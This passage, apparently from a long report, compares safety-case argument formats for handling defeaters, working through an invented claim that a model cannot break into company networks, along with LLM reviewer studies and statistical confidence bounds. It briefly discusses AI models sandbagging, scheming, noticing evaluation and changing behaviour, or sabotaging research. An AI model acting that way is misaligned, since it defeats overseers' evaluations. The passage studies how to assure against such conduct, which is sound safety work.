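Doubts that nobody has raised are a more basic problem. Rushby discusses the law that a metal bar expands in proportion to its change in temperature. The law holds unless the bar is partly encased in something rigid, or somebody is hammering one end flat, and the list of exceptions has no obvious end. He concedes that nobody can be certain of having found them all. He proposes justifying the list with evidence about how people searched for exceptions, and reusing argument templates from guidelines with a good record, such as those for aircraft software.

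That answer works best where engineers have decades of experience with similar systems. Developers of frontier AI have no comparable record, and a search method that found every important defeater for last year's model might miss one that depends on a newer model's new ability. Bloomfield and colleagues' report on defeaters leaves systematic search methods to a separate document. Under the report's rules, the top claim can be judged true whether developers refuted fifty defeaters or nobody raised any.

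## One AI evaluation argument written in each format

The easiest way to compare what the formats can record is to write the same argument in each. A published template for AI safety cases provides a realistic argument to copy.

### The cyber inability template

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, show how a developer could argue that a model is not capable enough to pose an unacceptable cyber risk. They use Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), and work down from a broad objective to particular test scores in three stages:

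1. The developer divides cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones. For conventional attacks, it lists "risk models", each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, someone like a data analyst uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure, and does as well as a person with one to three years of security experience.
2. The developer chooses tasks to stand in for each risk model. These are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to find a hidden string of text, the "flag", in a target system. The developer sets pass marks by estimating how attackers of different skill levels would score.
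3. The developer runs the tests and argues that the scores reflect what the model can really do.

Goemans and colleagues want developers to test at least the easiest risk models, because an AI model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

Sideclaims state what each step depends on. The step from test scores to ability has a sideclaim that there was no "underelicitation", which means failing to draw out the model's full ability. Goemans and colleagues consider two possible causes. The testers might not try hard enough, or the model might deliberately underperform, which is called sandbagging. To rule out the first in a demanding case, they want testers to keep improving the prompts, tools and fine-tuning until no known approach would predictably bring a large improvement. Independent reviewers should then read the transcripts. The template also includes the claim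 that these two causes cover all the key sources of underelicitation, but Goemans and colleagues leave it as an assumption without evidence.

The template also lists eight defeaters, including that evaluators have an incentive to choose tasks the model does badly on, and that a nation state may have better fine-tuning data than the testers. It suggests ways to mitigate some of the eight and leaves the rest to a full safety case. It describes a defeater as a reason why the evidence may not support a claim, which leaves no obvious place for a direct demonstration that the claim is false. The template includes monitoring after release, but only to support the claim about novel attacks.

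### An invented case

This invented example compresses the template's long chain into one main step. A developer builds 30 practice networks and hides a flag in each. Its model attempts each network ten times and never captures a flag. The developer concludes that the model cannot break into the networks of small companies.

There are three possible defeaters:

- Weak testing (undercutting): the testers used too few prompts and tools to draw out the model's full ability.
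- A scoring fault (undermining): the scoring script logged successes as failures.
- An outside break-in (rebutting): a user with no connection to the developer has used the model to break into a small company's network.

It helps to consider these one at a time, because an outside break-in would also suggest that something was wrong with the tests.

### In Toulmin's six parts

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
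| Grounds | The model captured no flag in 300 attempts on 30 practice networks |
| Qualifier | Presumably |
| Claim | The model cannot break into small company networks |
| Warrant | A model that always fails on a varied set of practice networks generally cannot break into similar real ones |
| Backing | Earlier models that failed on practice networks also failed on real ones |
| Rebuttal | Unless the testers did not draw out the model's full ability |

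Weak testing fits the rebuttal field exactly. The scoring fault attacks the grounds, so it would need an earlier argument of its own.

The outside break-in is harder to place. Toulmin's 1958 wording might allow "unless somebody has broken into such a network with the model" as a rebuttal, but his later textbook's wording would not. It would also be a poor rebuttal because it amounts to "unless the claim is false", which an author could add to any argument. A reader would learn nothing from it about why the tests might mislead.

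### In Friendly Argument Notation

All three defeaters can go in the "unless" block of Friendly Argument Notation (FAN), but labels in curly brackets allow a more precise layout. In one of his examples, Holloway labels a premise and then uses the label as the conclusion of a second argument with its own "unless" block. The same technique puts the scoring fault beside the evidence it attacks:

```
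believing
    The model cannot break into small company networks
is justified by applying
    the rule that a model which always fails on varied practice
    networks generally cannot break into similar real ones
to these premises
    The model captured no flag in 300 attempts {no-flags}
unless
    the testers did not draw out the model's full ability
    an outside user has broken into such a network with the model

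believing
    {no-flags}
is justified by these premises
    The scoring log shows 300 attempts and no flags
unless
    the scoring script logged successes as failures
```

Weak testing and the outside break-in still share a block, although they attack different things.

### In Goal Structuring Notation

In core Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), the argument would be a diagram with these elements, where indentation shows what supports or qualifies what:

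```
G1   Goal: The model cannot break into small company networks
  S1   Strategy: Argue from failure on similar practice networks
    A1   Assumption: The testers drew out the model's full ability
    G2   Goal: The model captured no flag in 300 attempts
      A2   Assumption: The scoring script worked correctly
      Sn1  Solution: Scoring log
```

In core GSN, an author who thinks of weak testing can only state that the testing was thorough, as in A1. Toulmin's version presents the same condition as a way the argument might fail, so a hurried reader could come away with a different impression. A2 treats the scoring fault similarly to A1. Core GSN has no place for the outside break-in, and an author who learned of it would have to change or delete G1.

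With the dialectic extension, a reviewer can attach all three defeaters as they are. The dashed arrows below represent challenges:

```
CG1   Goal: The testers did not draw out the model's
      full ability                                   - - -> S1
CSn1  Solution: Transcripts that contain flags       - - -> Sn1
CSn2  Solution: Recording of an outside break-in     - - -> G1
```

A reviewer who only suspects that the testing was weak can put GSN's hollow diamond on CG1 to show that nobody has developed the challenge yet. The extension therefore shows which doubts are still open better than a bare "unless" entry does.

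### In Assurance 2.0

Assurance 2.0 needs more statements, because the author has to write down what would make each step as good as deductive. This outline omits the evidence for the sideclaims:

```
CLAIM      The model cannot break into small company networks
  SIDECLAIM  The practice networks resemble small company networks
  SIDECLAIM  The testers drew out the model's full ability
  SUBCLAIM   The model captured no flag in 300 attempts
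    SIDECLAIM  The scoring script recorded every attempt correctly
    SUBCLAIM   The scoring log shows 300 attempts and no flags
      EVIDENCE   Scoring log
```

A strict reviewer would still reject the top step, since a model that has failed 300 times might succeed on the next attempt. The argument would need another sideclaim, stating that 300 attempts are enough.

The reviewer attaches weak testing to the sideclaim about full ability, and the scoring fault to the sideclaim about the script. In Toulmin's version, weak testing was an undercutting defeater of the main inference. Here the author has turned the condition into a premise, so the same doubt attacks that premise instead. How a doubt is classified among the three kinds of defeater therefore depends partly on how the author has written the argument.

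The reviewer can attach the outside break-in to the top claim in two ways, and neither is ideal. One is to enter "the model *can* break into small company networks" as an exact defeater, which makes the top claim false if established. But Bloomfield and colleagues intend exact defeaters for claims with no argument beneath them, and their software ignores any argument already there, so the 300 attempts would no longer count. If the recording then turned out to be fake, the exact defeater would be unsupported rather than false, and the top claim would stay unsupported until somebody removed the defeater.

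An exploratory defeater avoids this problem. The reviewer could enter "this recording shows the model breaking into such a network", which the developer could refute by showing that the recording is fake. The test results would then count again. However, if the recording is genuine, the top claim is still only "unsupported", as it was before anyone looked at the recording. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity, and a reader has to check the defeater's status to tell the two cases apart.

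### While nobody has examined the testing

Every format except core GSN can show weak testing as a doubt, and core GSN can at least mention the condition. The formats differ much more in what happens to the claim before anybody has investigated. In Toulmin Argumentation Logic (TAL), the main step would be:

`w: no_flags, Backed(w), ~weak_testing ⇒ cannot_break_in`

In the logic program for Assurance 2.0, it would take two rules:

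`full_ability :- test_report, -weak_testing`

`cannot_break_in :- no_flags, similar_networks, full_ability`

Under the first rule, a report on the prompts and tools counts as evidence that the testers drew out the model's full ability. The table shows what happens to the claim in four situations, assuming the argument has no other flaws.

| Situation | TAL, with ~ | Assurance 2.0, with - | GSN with challenges |
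|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has raised weak testing | Claim stands | Claim is true | Goal is unmarked |
| A reviewer has raised it, but nobody has investigated | Claim stands | Claim is unsupported | Depends on the team's process |
| Investigators find that the testing was weak | Claim loses its support | Claim is unsupported | Strategy gets a cross; experts judge the goal |
| Investigators find that the testing was thorough | Claim stands | Claim is true | Challenge gets a cross; goal is unmarked |

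TAL and Assurance 2.0 differ only in the second situation, which is important because a developer may have to decide whether to release a system before anyone has finished investigating.

GSN has no fixed rule for this situation. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group describes two possible processes and says that neither is definitive. In the first, a challenge defeats its target as soon as somebody draws it, and the target is restored only if somebody defeats the challenge. In the second, a challenge raises a doubt for the team to resolve later. Even under the first process, the cross would go on the strategy, and experts would decide whether the goal above it still held. FAN has no rule either. Holloway calls an argument cogent if it justifies belief to the required standard of confidence, so the reader has to decide how much an unanswered "unless" matters.

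Google DeepMind argued that a model lacked the stealth and the awareness of its own situation it would need to scheme, meaning to covertly pursue its own goals. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) objects that the company did not prove that the model was not sandbagging. This objection does not require evidence that the model was sandbagging. Its effect would depend on the format's default. In TAL it would not count against the claim, because a lack of proof against an exception is not an argument for it. In Assurance 2.0 it would leave DeepMind's claim unsupported until somebody refuted the objection.

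Whether a claim stands by default therefore matters more than whether the format has a rebuttal field. Suppose one company's form has an "unless" box but lets every claim stand until somebody proves an exception. Another company's form has no such box, but reviewers can write notes in the margin, and nobody may rely on a claim until its notes are answered. A developer in a hurry could fill in the first form honestly, never check whether the testing was weak, and still report that the model cannot break into company networks. On the second form, a reviewer's note about the testing would stop anyone from relying on that claim until it was answered.

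However, no default can help with a doubt that nobody has raised, and an "unless" box might still prompt somebody to raise it.

### Frivolous doubts

In Assurance 2.0, any doubt about a claim, even a vague note, suspends that claim and the claims above it. This gives a lot of power to anyone willing to raise doubts. If a developer applied this rule to the cyber template, one vague complaint about the prompts would suspend the claim about the test, then the claims about the risk model, conventional attacks and cyber risk, and finally the overall objective.

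Toulmin recognised a similar problem. In a passage Bex and Prakken quote, he imagines Smith challenging Jones's warrant, then the warrant Jones uses to defend it, and so on. If people never accepted a warrant provisionally, Toulmin wrote, "argument could scarcely begin". The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group adds that somebody can always, in theory, find an undercutting argument against an inductive step. It advises reviewers to use judgement to avoid "chasing an unattainable deductive argument".

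The objection is right that frivolous doubts cause delay, but the delay is usually just the time it takes to dismiss them, which Assurance 2.0 allows when a doubt is unwarranted. By contrast, if a serious doubt has no effect until somebody proves it, the developer might release a dangerous model. It is harder to decide who may dismiss doubts, because the suspension would not constrain a developer who could dismiss them without giving reasons.

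*Defeater Cards* (2026) offers a partial solution. It proposes recording each defeater's severity, the criteria for including it, and the rationale for including or dismissing it. A reviewer who suspected weak testing might have to name a tool or prompting method that the testers left out. A developer who dismissed the suspicion would have to record reasons that others could check. The cards are also meant to counter the opposite abuse, in which superficial defeaters inflate confidence in a case.

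Another option is to choose the default separately for each doubt. *The Carneades Model of Argument and Burden of Proof*, by Gordon, Prakken and Walton, distinguishes ordinary premises, assumptions and exceptions, so that different people can have the burden of proving different parts of an argument. An exception matters only if the opponent establishes it, as with TAL's "~". An assumption holds until somebody questions it, and then the person making the argument has to support it. This is close to the rule in Assurance 2.0.

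This would work well for the invented case. The developer has the model, the prompts and the logs, so it should have to answer specific doubts about weak testing or the scoring script. But it could never prove that nobody has used the model to break into a company network, so it would be fairer to ask the person reporting a break-in for evidence before suspending the claim.

A team might also decide to accept an open doubt. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a safety case with a table of defeaters, some still open, and warns readers not to treat this as evidence that the case will fail. Many of the defeaters would be fatal to an argument that relied only on the model's inability, but this case relies heavily on control mechanisms and other safeguards.

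That is reasonable if the safeguards are sufficient by themselves. But in Assurance 2.0, an unresolved doubt about inability would leave the top claim unsupported no matter how good the safeguards were. Removing the inability argument would avoid this, and according to the paper, there is a strong case for doing so.

### Where each defeater goes

The last column shows what happens to the claim after a reviewer has raised weak testing but before anybody has investigated it.

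| Format | Weak testing (undercutting) | Scoring fault (undermining) | Outside break-in (rebutting) | Claim while weak testing is unexamined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toulmin's six parts, as read in TAL | Rebuttal field | No place; needs an earlier argument | No place | Stands |
| FAN | "Unless" block | "Unless" block, preferably in a separate argument for the premise | "Unless" block | No rule |
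| Core GSN | Only as an assumption that denies it | Only as an assumption that denies it | No place | No rule; the diagram assumes thorough testing |
| GSN with the dialectic extension | Challenge to the strategy | Challenge to the solution | Challenge to the top goal | No fixed rule |
| Assurance 2.0 | Defeater on the sideclaim about full ability | Defeater on the sideclaim about the script | Defeater on the top claim | Unsupported |

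## Do explicit fields help people find defeaters?

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that gives one group of people a safety argument in Toulmin's fields, gives another group the same argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), and counts the flaws each group finds. Such an experiment would test whether an "unless" field prompts people to think of exceptions. The nearest evidence comes from tests of language models, a proposed form for documenting defeaters, and the defeaters listed in published AI safety cases.

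### Language models as reviewers

In an early test, Shahandashti and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo 22 questions about eliminative argumentation. Eight were about how the parts of the notation connect, seven were about what the parts mean, and seven were production tasks, such as producing a sample claim with a rebutting defeater. Two researchers rated the answers from 1 (totally correct) to 5 (incorrect). The average rating was 1.40 overall and 1.35 for the production tasks.

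These scores show that the model knew the notation. But the model made up both the claim and the objection, so it didn't have to find a flaw in somebody else's argument. Shahandashti and colleagues left that task for a later phase, and they did not score undercutting defeaters separately.

Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, had four models review four published GSN cases, including one for a pump that delivers painkillers and one for part of Baidu's self-driving software. The models reviewed each case against four criteria from the GSN standard. One of these, "argument criticism and defeat", includes looking for defeaters. Yu and colleagues used three kinds of prompt and ran each combination five times, which produced 960 reviews.

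Comparing two of this study's prompt types gives a rough test of explicit fields. The simplest type described GSN and the criterion, and left the format of the review open. The second added step-by-step instructions with slots to fill in, including one for each defeater and the element it attacks. The third also included a worked example. Comparing the first two is only a rough test because the reviewers were models rather than people, and the instructions changed along with the slots.

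The table shows the average ratings for "argument criticism and defeat", where 1 is best and 5 is worst.

| Model | Informativeness, open prompt | Informativeness, with slots | Usefulness, open prompt | Usefulness, with slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.65 | 1.70 | 4.55 | 3.45 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.95 | 1.65 | 3.85 | 3.20 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.00 | 1.25 | 3.40 | 2.70 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.85 | 1.55 | 4.15 | 3.55 |

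Every model improved on both measures, but informativeness improved about twice as much as usefulness. One would expect this if the slots mainly added explanation to the reviews, because a review that names a defeater and its target looks more informative even if the defeater is trivial.

The study can't show whether the slots also helped the models find more real flaws, because there was no list of real flaws to check against. One person rated all 960 reviews, after agreeing on guidelines with a colleague. Yu and colleagues did not score undercutting defeaters separately.

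Some of the cases did contain known clerical errors, such as two elements with the same label, and the models consistently found at least half of these duplicates. But the slots may also have led the models to leave out other problems. Three of the models pointed out elements that broke GSN's naming conventions when given the open prompt, but sometimes stopped doing so when given the structured prompts. If people react in the same way, a form could help them find the problems it has fields for while drawing their attention away from others.

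Separate scores for undercutting defeaters would also have needed clearer labels. In one review, DeepSeek-R1 generated the objection that the same operational logs supported two different goals and might not cover both. Yu and colleagues call this a rebuttal defeater. They took their terms from GSN's dialectic extension, which defines them differently from Pollock. By Pollock's definition, the objection is an undercutting defeater, because it could hold even if the logs were accurate and both goals true.

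Several studies from 2024 used GPT models to generate defeaters, and a 2025 review by Graydon and Lehman concluded that it was too early to say whether language models can do this kind of work. All the models named here are well behind the best ones available in late 2026, so their mistakes are weak evidence of what a current model would miss. Even with a better model, raters can only judge how good a review looks unless they have a list of the safety case's real flaws.

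### What a Defeater Card records

*Defeater Cards* proposes a standard form for documenting each defeater. It derives 16 criteria from 46 papers, some about safety cases and others about related practices such as documenting AI models. The criteria cover where a defeater came from, who raised it, why it matters, how the team dealt with it, and what challenges and replies followed. The form has a block of reference details and six sections headed What, Why, Who, When, Where and How.

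| Toulmin's part | Nearest entry on a Defeater Card |
|---|---|
| Claim or grounds | The affected claim or piece of evidence |
| Warrant | None, though an author may describe it in the rationale |
| Backing | None |
| Qualifier | None for the claim; the card rates how serious the doubt is |
| Rebuttal | Description of the defeater |
| No equivalent | Source, reviewers' expertise, trigger, mitigation, remaining risk, status |

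The last row contains most of what a bare "unless" leaves out. The status shows whether a doubt is open, and the source shows whether it came from an expert's guess or a real incident. The card is less suited to recording doubts about the inference itself. Its target entry names a claim or a piece of evidence, with no obvious place for the link between them, and its suggested types are "logical", "evidence-based" and "contextual" rather than Pollock's.

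The first of two case studies, about a small drone that flies beyond its operator's sight, shows the effect. The claim is that the drone's detect-and-avoid system, which combines several sensors, reliably identifies nearby hazards. According to the card, the sensors sometimes disagree, and the system then switches between avoiding an obstacle and ignoring it. This delayed evasive manoeuvres in two of eight test flights, which is a reason to think the claim is false.

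The rationale adds a different doubt. The safety argument assumes that several sensors are more reliable than one, but poor calibration can make their errors reinforce each other. This would undercut the inference from multiple sensors to reliability even if every test flight had gone well. The card gives both doubts the same type, "evidence validity".

The card is still a much better record than an "unless" entry, but it is less clear that it helps anyone *discover* a defeater. The drone's problem emerged when people analysed data from simulated trials, and real flights then confirmed it. In the second case study, on circuits made of DNA, the defeater came from drift that researchers observed in the laboratory. Both defeaters came from tests of the system rather than from the form.

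*Defeater Cards* argues that the form helps people find defeaters. It reports that the DNA card brought out assumptions about reaction speeds that the original argument had left implicit. It also criticizes several published defeaters for amounting to "Unless it doesn't work", and says that the card's questions encourage people to work out how the failure would happen. That seems likely, since it is hard to fill in a trigger and an affected component for a doubt that vague. But no comparison group did the same work without a card, and the paper leaves user studies to future work.

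It also warns of "defeater hacking", in which a team leaves out or misclassifies defeaters to make a case look stronger. A longer form does not prevent this, because a team could carefully fill in twenty cards about minor problems and omit the problem that would delay the release.

### Defeaters in published AI cases

Published cases show which defeaters people thought worth writing down, though not which ones they missed. Three are useful here because they list defeaters individually:

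- Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote argument templates for autonomous systems that use machine learning, with a self-driving vehicle as the main example.
- Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outlined an argument that an AI agent doing research inside an AI company would not sabotage the work. The developer would train the agent by having AI systems debate each other, with rewards meant to favour honest answers.
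- *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* works through a case for RobotCorp, a fictional maker of robots that share a workspace with people. RobotCorp wants a coding agent based on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 to write some of its software.

The table sorts their defeaters by what each one attacks. The sorting is approximate because it depends partly on how the authors divided their arguments into claims and steps.

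| Case | Defeaters | Kinds | How people found them | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle templates | 18 about requirements and 13 about safety monitors, among others | Mixed, with many general difficulties | Two expert workshops | No status given |
| Debate sketch | 12 | About 7 undercutting and 5 rebutting | Not recorded | No status given |
| RobotCorp | 18 | About 11 undercutting, 4 rebutting and 1 undermining; 2 fit no kind | Earlier case and its review, brainstorm, logic checks, drafting | 17 |

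The vehicle templates show what a brainstorm produces. Some entries are precise, such as the undercutting defeater that testing might not cover all the conditions in which a safety monitor has to work. Others, such as "Contractual issues", are worries about the whole project, and somebody would have to work out which step they threaten. Each entry comes with possible mitigations, but these are templates, so they don't record whether anyone carried the mitigations out.

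Every requirements defeater the experts raised also had a place somewhere in the overall case. Bloomfield and colleagues take this as some assurance that the structure is sound. But the structure may have influenced which defeaters the experts thought of. The researchers had presented parts of the templates at the workshops, and people who have just seen a list of topics tend to think of problems under those topics.

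The debate sketch has clearer examples of both main kinds. It suggests checking human judges against known answers in mathematics, but notes that good results there might not carry over to questions whose answers nobody can check, which is an undercutting defeater. It also warns that a debater could defend a false claim by using one term in two senses in different parts of an argument, which is a reason to doubt that this form of debate tends to find the truth. None of the 12 disputes a test result, which is unsurprising because most of the evidence is hypothetical.

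The sketch gives no status for its defeaters, and its replies to them vary a lot. Buhl and colleagues answer one by assuming that the agent is not capable enough to manipulate its own training. They admit that they have no good evidence against another, that training gets stuck before the models learn to debate well. They also leave two evidence boxes blank where they do not know what would support a claim, which is a simple way to show that a step is unfinished without a field for exceptions.

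The RobotCorp case has the most complete record, because its table gives each defeater's target, status and severity. One of the undercutting defeaters is that a model might recognise that it is being evaluated and change its behaviour. The undermining defeater is that the human scores compared with the model's are noisy, and the comparison reverses on two of five tasks. The two defeaters that don't fit any of the kinds are a term without a precise definition and a numerical safety target that nobody derived.

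The team resolved the one defeater that is no longer open by replacing the part of the argument it challenged, not by refuting it. The defeater was that the argument lacked evidence for its assumption that oversight designed for people would work equally well on AI agents. The team responded similarly to a separate list of ten defeaters about code oversight. Four lapsed because the new argument no longer assumed that a human reviewer could outwit the agent, and the team added separate claims to address three about timing. It moved the possibility of deliberate underperformance to another branch of the case, set aside part of a doubt about requirements, and relied on the robot's physical safety limits for the last one.

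Undercutting defeaters are the largest group in both the debate sketch and the RobotCorp case, which supports giving them a clear place in any format. Both teams used Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) with an added symbol for defeaters, so people can evidently find many undercutting defeaters without Toulmin's rebuttal field. But these cases cannot show what would have happened if the notation had no explicit place for doubts.

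### The field, the reviewer or the time

People may find more defeaters after adopting a new method because it added new fields, brought in outside reviewers, or made them spend longer looking. In the RobotCorp trial, a team of four looked for problems in several ways over 12 weeks, which provides some evidence about all three explanations.

Of the ways to find defeaters, outside review has the best support. RobotCorp's safety case was based on one that Google DeepMind had written for its own use, and it included several defeaters that external reviewers had raised against DeepMind's case. The team later compared its argument with guidance on human insiders from Britain's National Protective Security Authority, and found that it had not considered whether the agent could help an outside attacker reach the company's systems. That possibility is not among the 18 defeaters in the table. The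 comparison brought in knowledge from another field, which adding a box to the diagram could not have done.

Prompted search also has some support. The team looked for "felicitous falsehoods", simplifications that are not literally true but are true enough for the decision. It tested four candidates in the part of the argument inherited from DeepMind, and none qualified. Three became defeaters, and the team had already replaced the fourth. This shows that a specific question can direct people to weak assumptions. However, the search partly rediscovered known problems, since DeepMind and the external reviewers had already raised doubts about at least one of these assumptions.

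A second look may help even when the same people do it. Members of the team wrote statements of what they personally understood about the case and found gaps, even though they had worked on it directly. Since an outsider's perspective can't explain this, the cause could be the extra time or the new questions, but the trial doesn't show which.

The trial does not record how long the team spent on each method or which method first produced each defeater. The vehicle workshops both brought in outside experts and set aside time for objections, so the effects of those two changes are also hard to separate. Based on this very limited evidence, a developer with a limited budget should probably pay for an outside reviewer before redesigning its forms.

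The format could still matter to that reviewer. Yu and colleagues describe how reviewers of long safety cases have to find the argument in hundreds of pages, and may comment on the presentation instead of the reasoning. They usually also know less about the system than its developers. If each step stated its warrant, an outsider could start criticising sooner, so the field would save time even if the empty box prompted no new ideas.

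### An experiment with planted defeaters

The RobotCorp team planned two tests that suggest a way to separate these explanations. In one, an expert would plant an error in the safety case and ask the decision-maker to find it. In the other, two groups would review code for faults, but only one would see the coding agent's explanation of its changes. The team ran neither. An experiment on formats could combine the two ideas:

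1. Experimenters prepare a file about an invented model that failed to break into 30 practice networks. It contains the scores, a list of the model's tools, a description of the networks and extracts from the transcripts.
2. They plant four undercutting defeaters in the file. The tool list omits a program that most attackers use, all 30 networks have the same configuration, every attempt ended after ten minutes, and in some transcripts the model remarks that it is probably being tested.
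3. They also plant one undermining defeater, a score that differs between two logs, and one rebutting defeater, a report of a real break-in.
4. Each participant reads the file and writes a short argument that the model cannot break into company networks.
5. Assistants put each argument into one of three formats: plain text, the same text with an "unless" box under each step, or a GSN diagram to which a reviewer can add challenges. The warrant appears in the same words in all three, so that a difference between the formats cannot come from stating it.
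6. Half the participants review their own argument and half review somebody else's. Within each half, some have 30 minutes and others have 90.

Everyone should receive the same instruction, to list reasons why the evidence might be wrong, might not support the claim, or might be outweighed by other evidence. Otherwise the experiment would test the effect of a hint given only to the "unless" group. Authors and outsiders also start with the same knowledge, because every participant has read the same file, so testing the value of different expertise would require another group, such as people who investigate human insiders.

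Judges who do not know which format each reviewer used would count the planted defeaters that reviewer found. They should count "All 30 networks have the same configuration, so the model may have failed 30 times for one reason", but not "The tests may be inadequate", which applies to any evaluation. They would count mistaken objections separately, since people may write something merely to fill an empty box.

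| If this matters | The results should show |
|---|---|
| The rebuttal field | The "unless" group finds more undercutting defeaters than the others, with the same reviewers and time |
| Independence | People find more in somebody else's argument than in their own, in every format |
| Time | People with 90 minutes find more than people with 30, in every format |

More than one of these could be true. The "unless" box might help authors but not outsiders, in which case it would be a low-effort partial substitute for an outside reviewer. It might also help only when time is short.

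The experiment would need a fair number of people. Suppose the share of planted undercutting defeaters that each reviewer finds has a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, and the experimenters want to detect a 15-point difference between two formats. With the usual 5% threshold for a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of people per format is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.30² ÷ 0.15² ≈ 63

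Comparing three formats would take about 190 people, or 16 in each of the 12 combinations of format, reviewer and time. Testing whether the box helps authors *more* than outsiders would take about four times as many people, if the difference were the same size.

Few organisations could recruit that many safety engineers, but running the same experiment on language models would be much cheaper. A model could review its argument in the conversation where it wrote it, while a fresh copy reviewed the same argument without that history. The results would apply only to models, but they would show how many known flaws the models found, unlike the ratings in Yu and colleagues' study.

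Experimenters can plant only flaws that someone has already thought of, so a format could help people find all six defeaters in the file without helping them find a doubt that no one has imagined. The participants would also have no reason to overlook a flaw, whereas a developer waiting to release a model has one. The experimenters could test the effect of this incentive by paying some participants a bonus if a panel approved their argument.

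## Where qualifiers and rebuttals fail for probabilistic evidence

A reviewer who finds every defeater in an argument still has to work out how much each one weakens the claim. In Toulmin's model, an author records this in the qualifier and rebuttal fields. These fields work well when an exception removes all the support for a claim, as in Toulmin's example, where Harry's birth in Bermuda doesn't show that he is a British subject if both his parents were aliens. They work less well for test results, where a doubt usually makes a claim only somewhat less likely.

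Toulmin's claim that Petersen is almost certainly not a Roman Catholic rests on the statistic that fewer than 2% of Swedes are Roman Catholics. Toulmin allows an exception if Petersen was born in a Roman Catholic country. In *Probability*, a chapter of *The Uses of Argument*, Toulmin argues that people say "probably" to commit themselves guardedly to a claim. The percentage is a reason for the commitment, not the meaning of the word, which explains how someone with no statistics can sensibly say it will probably rain. Toulmin thought mathematics could sharpen the standards for using such words without changing what people use them for.

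Some exceptions should weaken a claim without removing its support. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of Swedes were born in Roman Catholic countries, and that 20% of that group are Roman Catholics, compared with 1% of other Swedes. About 2% of all Swedes are then Roman Catholics. If a certificate shows that Petersen, a Swede, was born in Spain, the chance that he is a Roman Catholic rises from 2% to 20%. The claim that he is not one should therefore weaken from "almost certainly" to "probably". Toulmin Argumentation Logic (TAL) treats both phrases alike, and the exception would remove the claim's support altogether.

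### What "very likely" leaves out

In the invented evaluation, a model fails ten times on each of 30 practice networks. Suppose its developer writes that the model "very likely" cannot break into small company networks. One reader might take this to mean the model probably lacks the ability. Another might think it has the ability but usually fails, and a third might think it can break into a few networks but not most.

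A number forces the developer to choose between these meanings. The usual calculation for a run of failures goes like this:

1. Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰.
2. Find the value of p that makes this chance 5%. It is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1%.
3. If the success rate were any higher than 1%, more than 95% of such evaluations would have included at least one success. Statisticians call 1% the 95% upper confidence bound.

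The attempts may not be independent, however. If the model either breaks into a given network every time or never does, ten attempts on that network provide no more information than one. The developer then has 30 results instead of 300, and the bound rises to about 9.5%. If all 30 networks also have the same configuration, so that the model breaks into either all of them or none, there is effectively one result and the bound is 95%.

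| Confidence level | Bound if all 300 attempts are independent | Bound if the ten attempts on each network stand or fall together |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.8% | 7.4% |
| 95% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 99% | 1.5% | 14.2% |

"Very likely to fail" could describe every figure in the table. Even the most favourable figures may offer little reassurance, since an attacker with a 1% chance per attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. Testing also quickly becomes impractical for showing very low success rates. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in ten million per attempt, a developer would need about 30 million independent attempts with no successes.

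"Very likely" can also describe either the system or the author's confidence in a claim about it. Barrett and colleagues compare this to a weather forecaster who predicts a sunny day and has been right 19 times out of 20. The 95% describes the forecaster's record, while the forecast might be of sunshine or a chance of rain. Bloomfield and Rushby make the same distinction between being 99.9% confident that a system has no critical faults and claiming that it works 99.9% of the time.

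They give a formula that shows why the difference matters. In terms of the invented evaluation, let c be the developer's confidence that the model lacks the ability, and let p be its success rate per attempt if it has the ability. Then:

P(no break-in during n attempts) = c + (1 − c)(1 − p)ⁿ

If the probability that the model lacks the ability to break in (c) is 90%, and each attempt by a model with the ability succeeds 1% of the time (p), the next attempt has a 0.1% chance of succeeding. The chance of no break-in during 1,000 attempts is about 90%. If the model certainly has the ability but succeeds only 0.1% of the time, the next attempt is just as likely to succeed, yet the chance of no break-in during 1,000 attempts is only 37%. Repeated attempts add less risk in the first case because most of the uncertainty is about whether the model has the ability at all, while in the second each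 attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of succeeding.

Bloomfield and Rushby developed this reasoning for equipment such as aircraft software, where operating experience can gradually extend the period a prediction covers. They report that if initial confidence in the absence of faults exceeds 90%, the worst-case prediction is well above that floor once failure-free use exceeds a tenth of the total use in question. By that rule, 300 trouble-free attempts would help support a prediction covering fewer than 3,000 attempts in total. A widely available model could face that many very soon after release, and the rule also assumes that the test attempts resembled those made after release.

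### Three claims that are each 90% likely

A safety claim normally depends on several others. Suppose the developer needs all of three subclaims to be true: that the practice networks resemble real ones, that the testers drew out the model's full ability, and that the scoring was correct. Each is 90% likely. The chance that all three are true depends on how they are related:

- If they are independent, it is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%.
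- If no two of them can be false together, the three 10% doubts add up to 30%, which leaves 70%.
- If they are either all true or all false, it is 90%.

Toulmin's qualifiers have no rule for combining the uncertainty of several subclaims. An author with three "very likely" subclaims might reasonably call the main claim "very likely" or only "likely". If ten subclaims each have a 90% probability, the probability that all ten are true is 35% if they are independent, but could be anywhere from zero to 90% depending on how they are related. A claim that needs all of its "very likely" subclaims to be true could therefore be unlikely.

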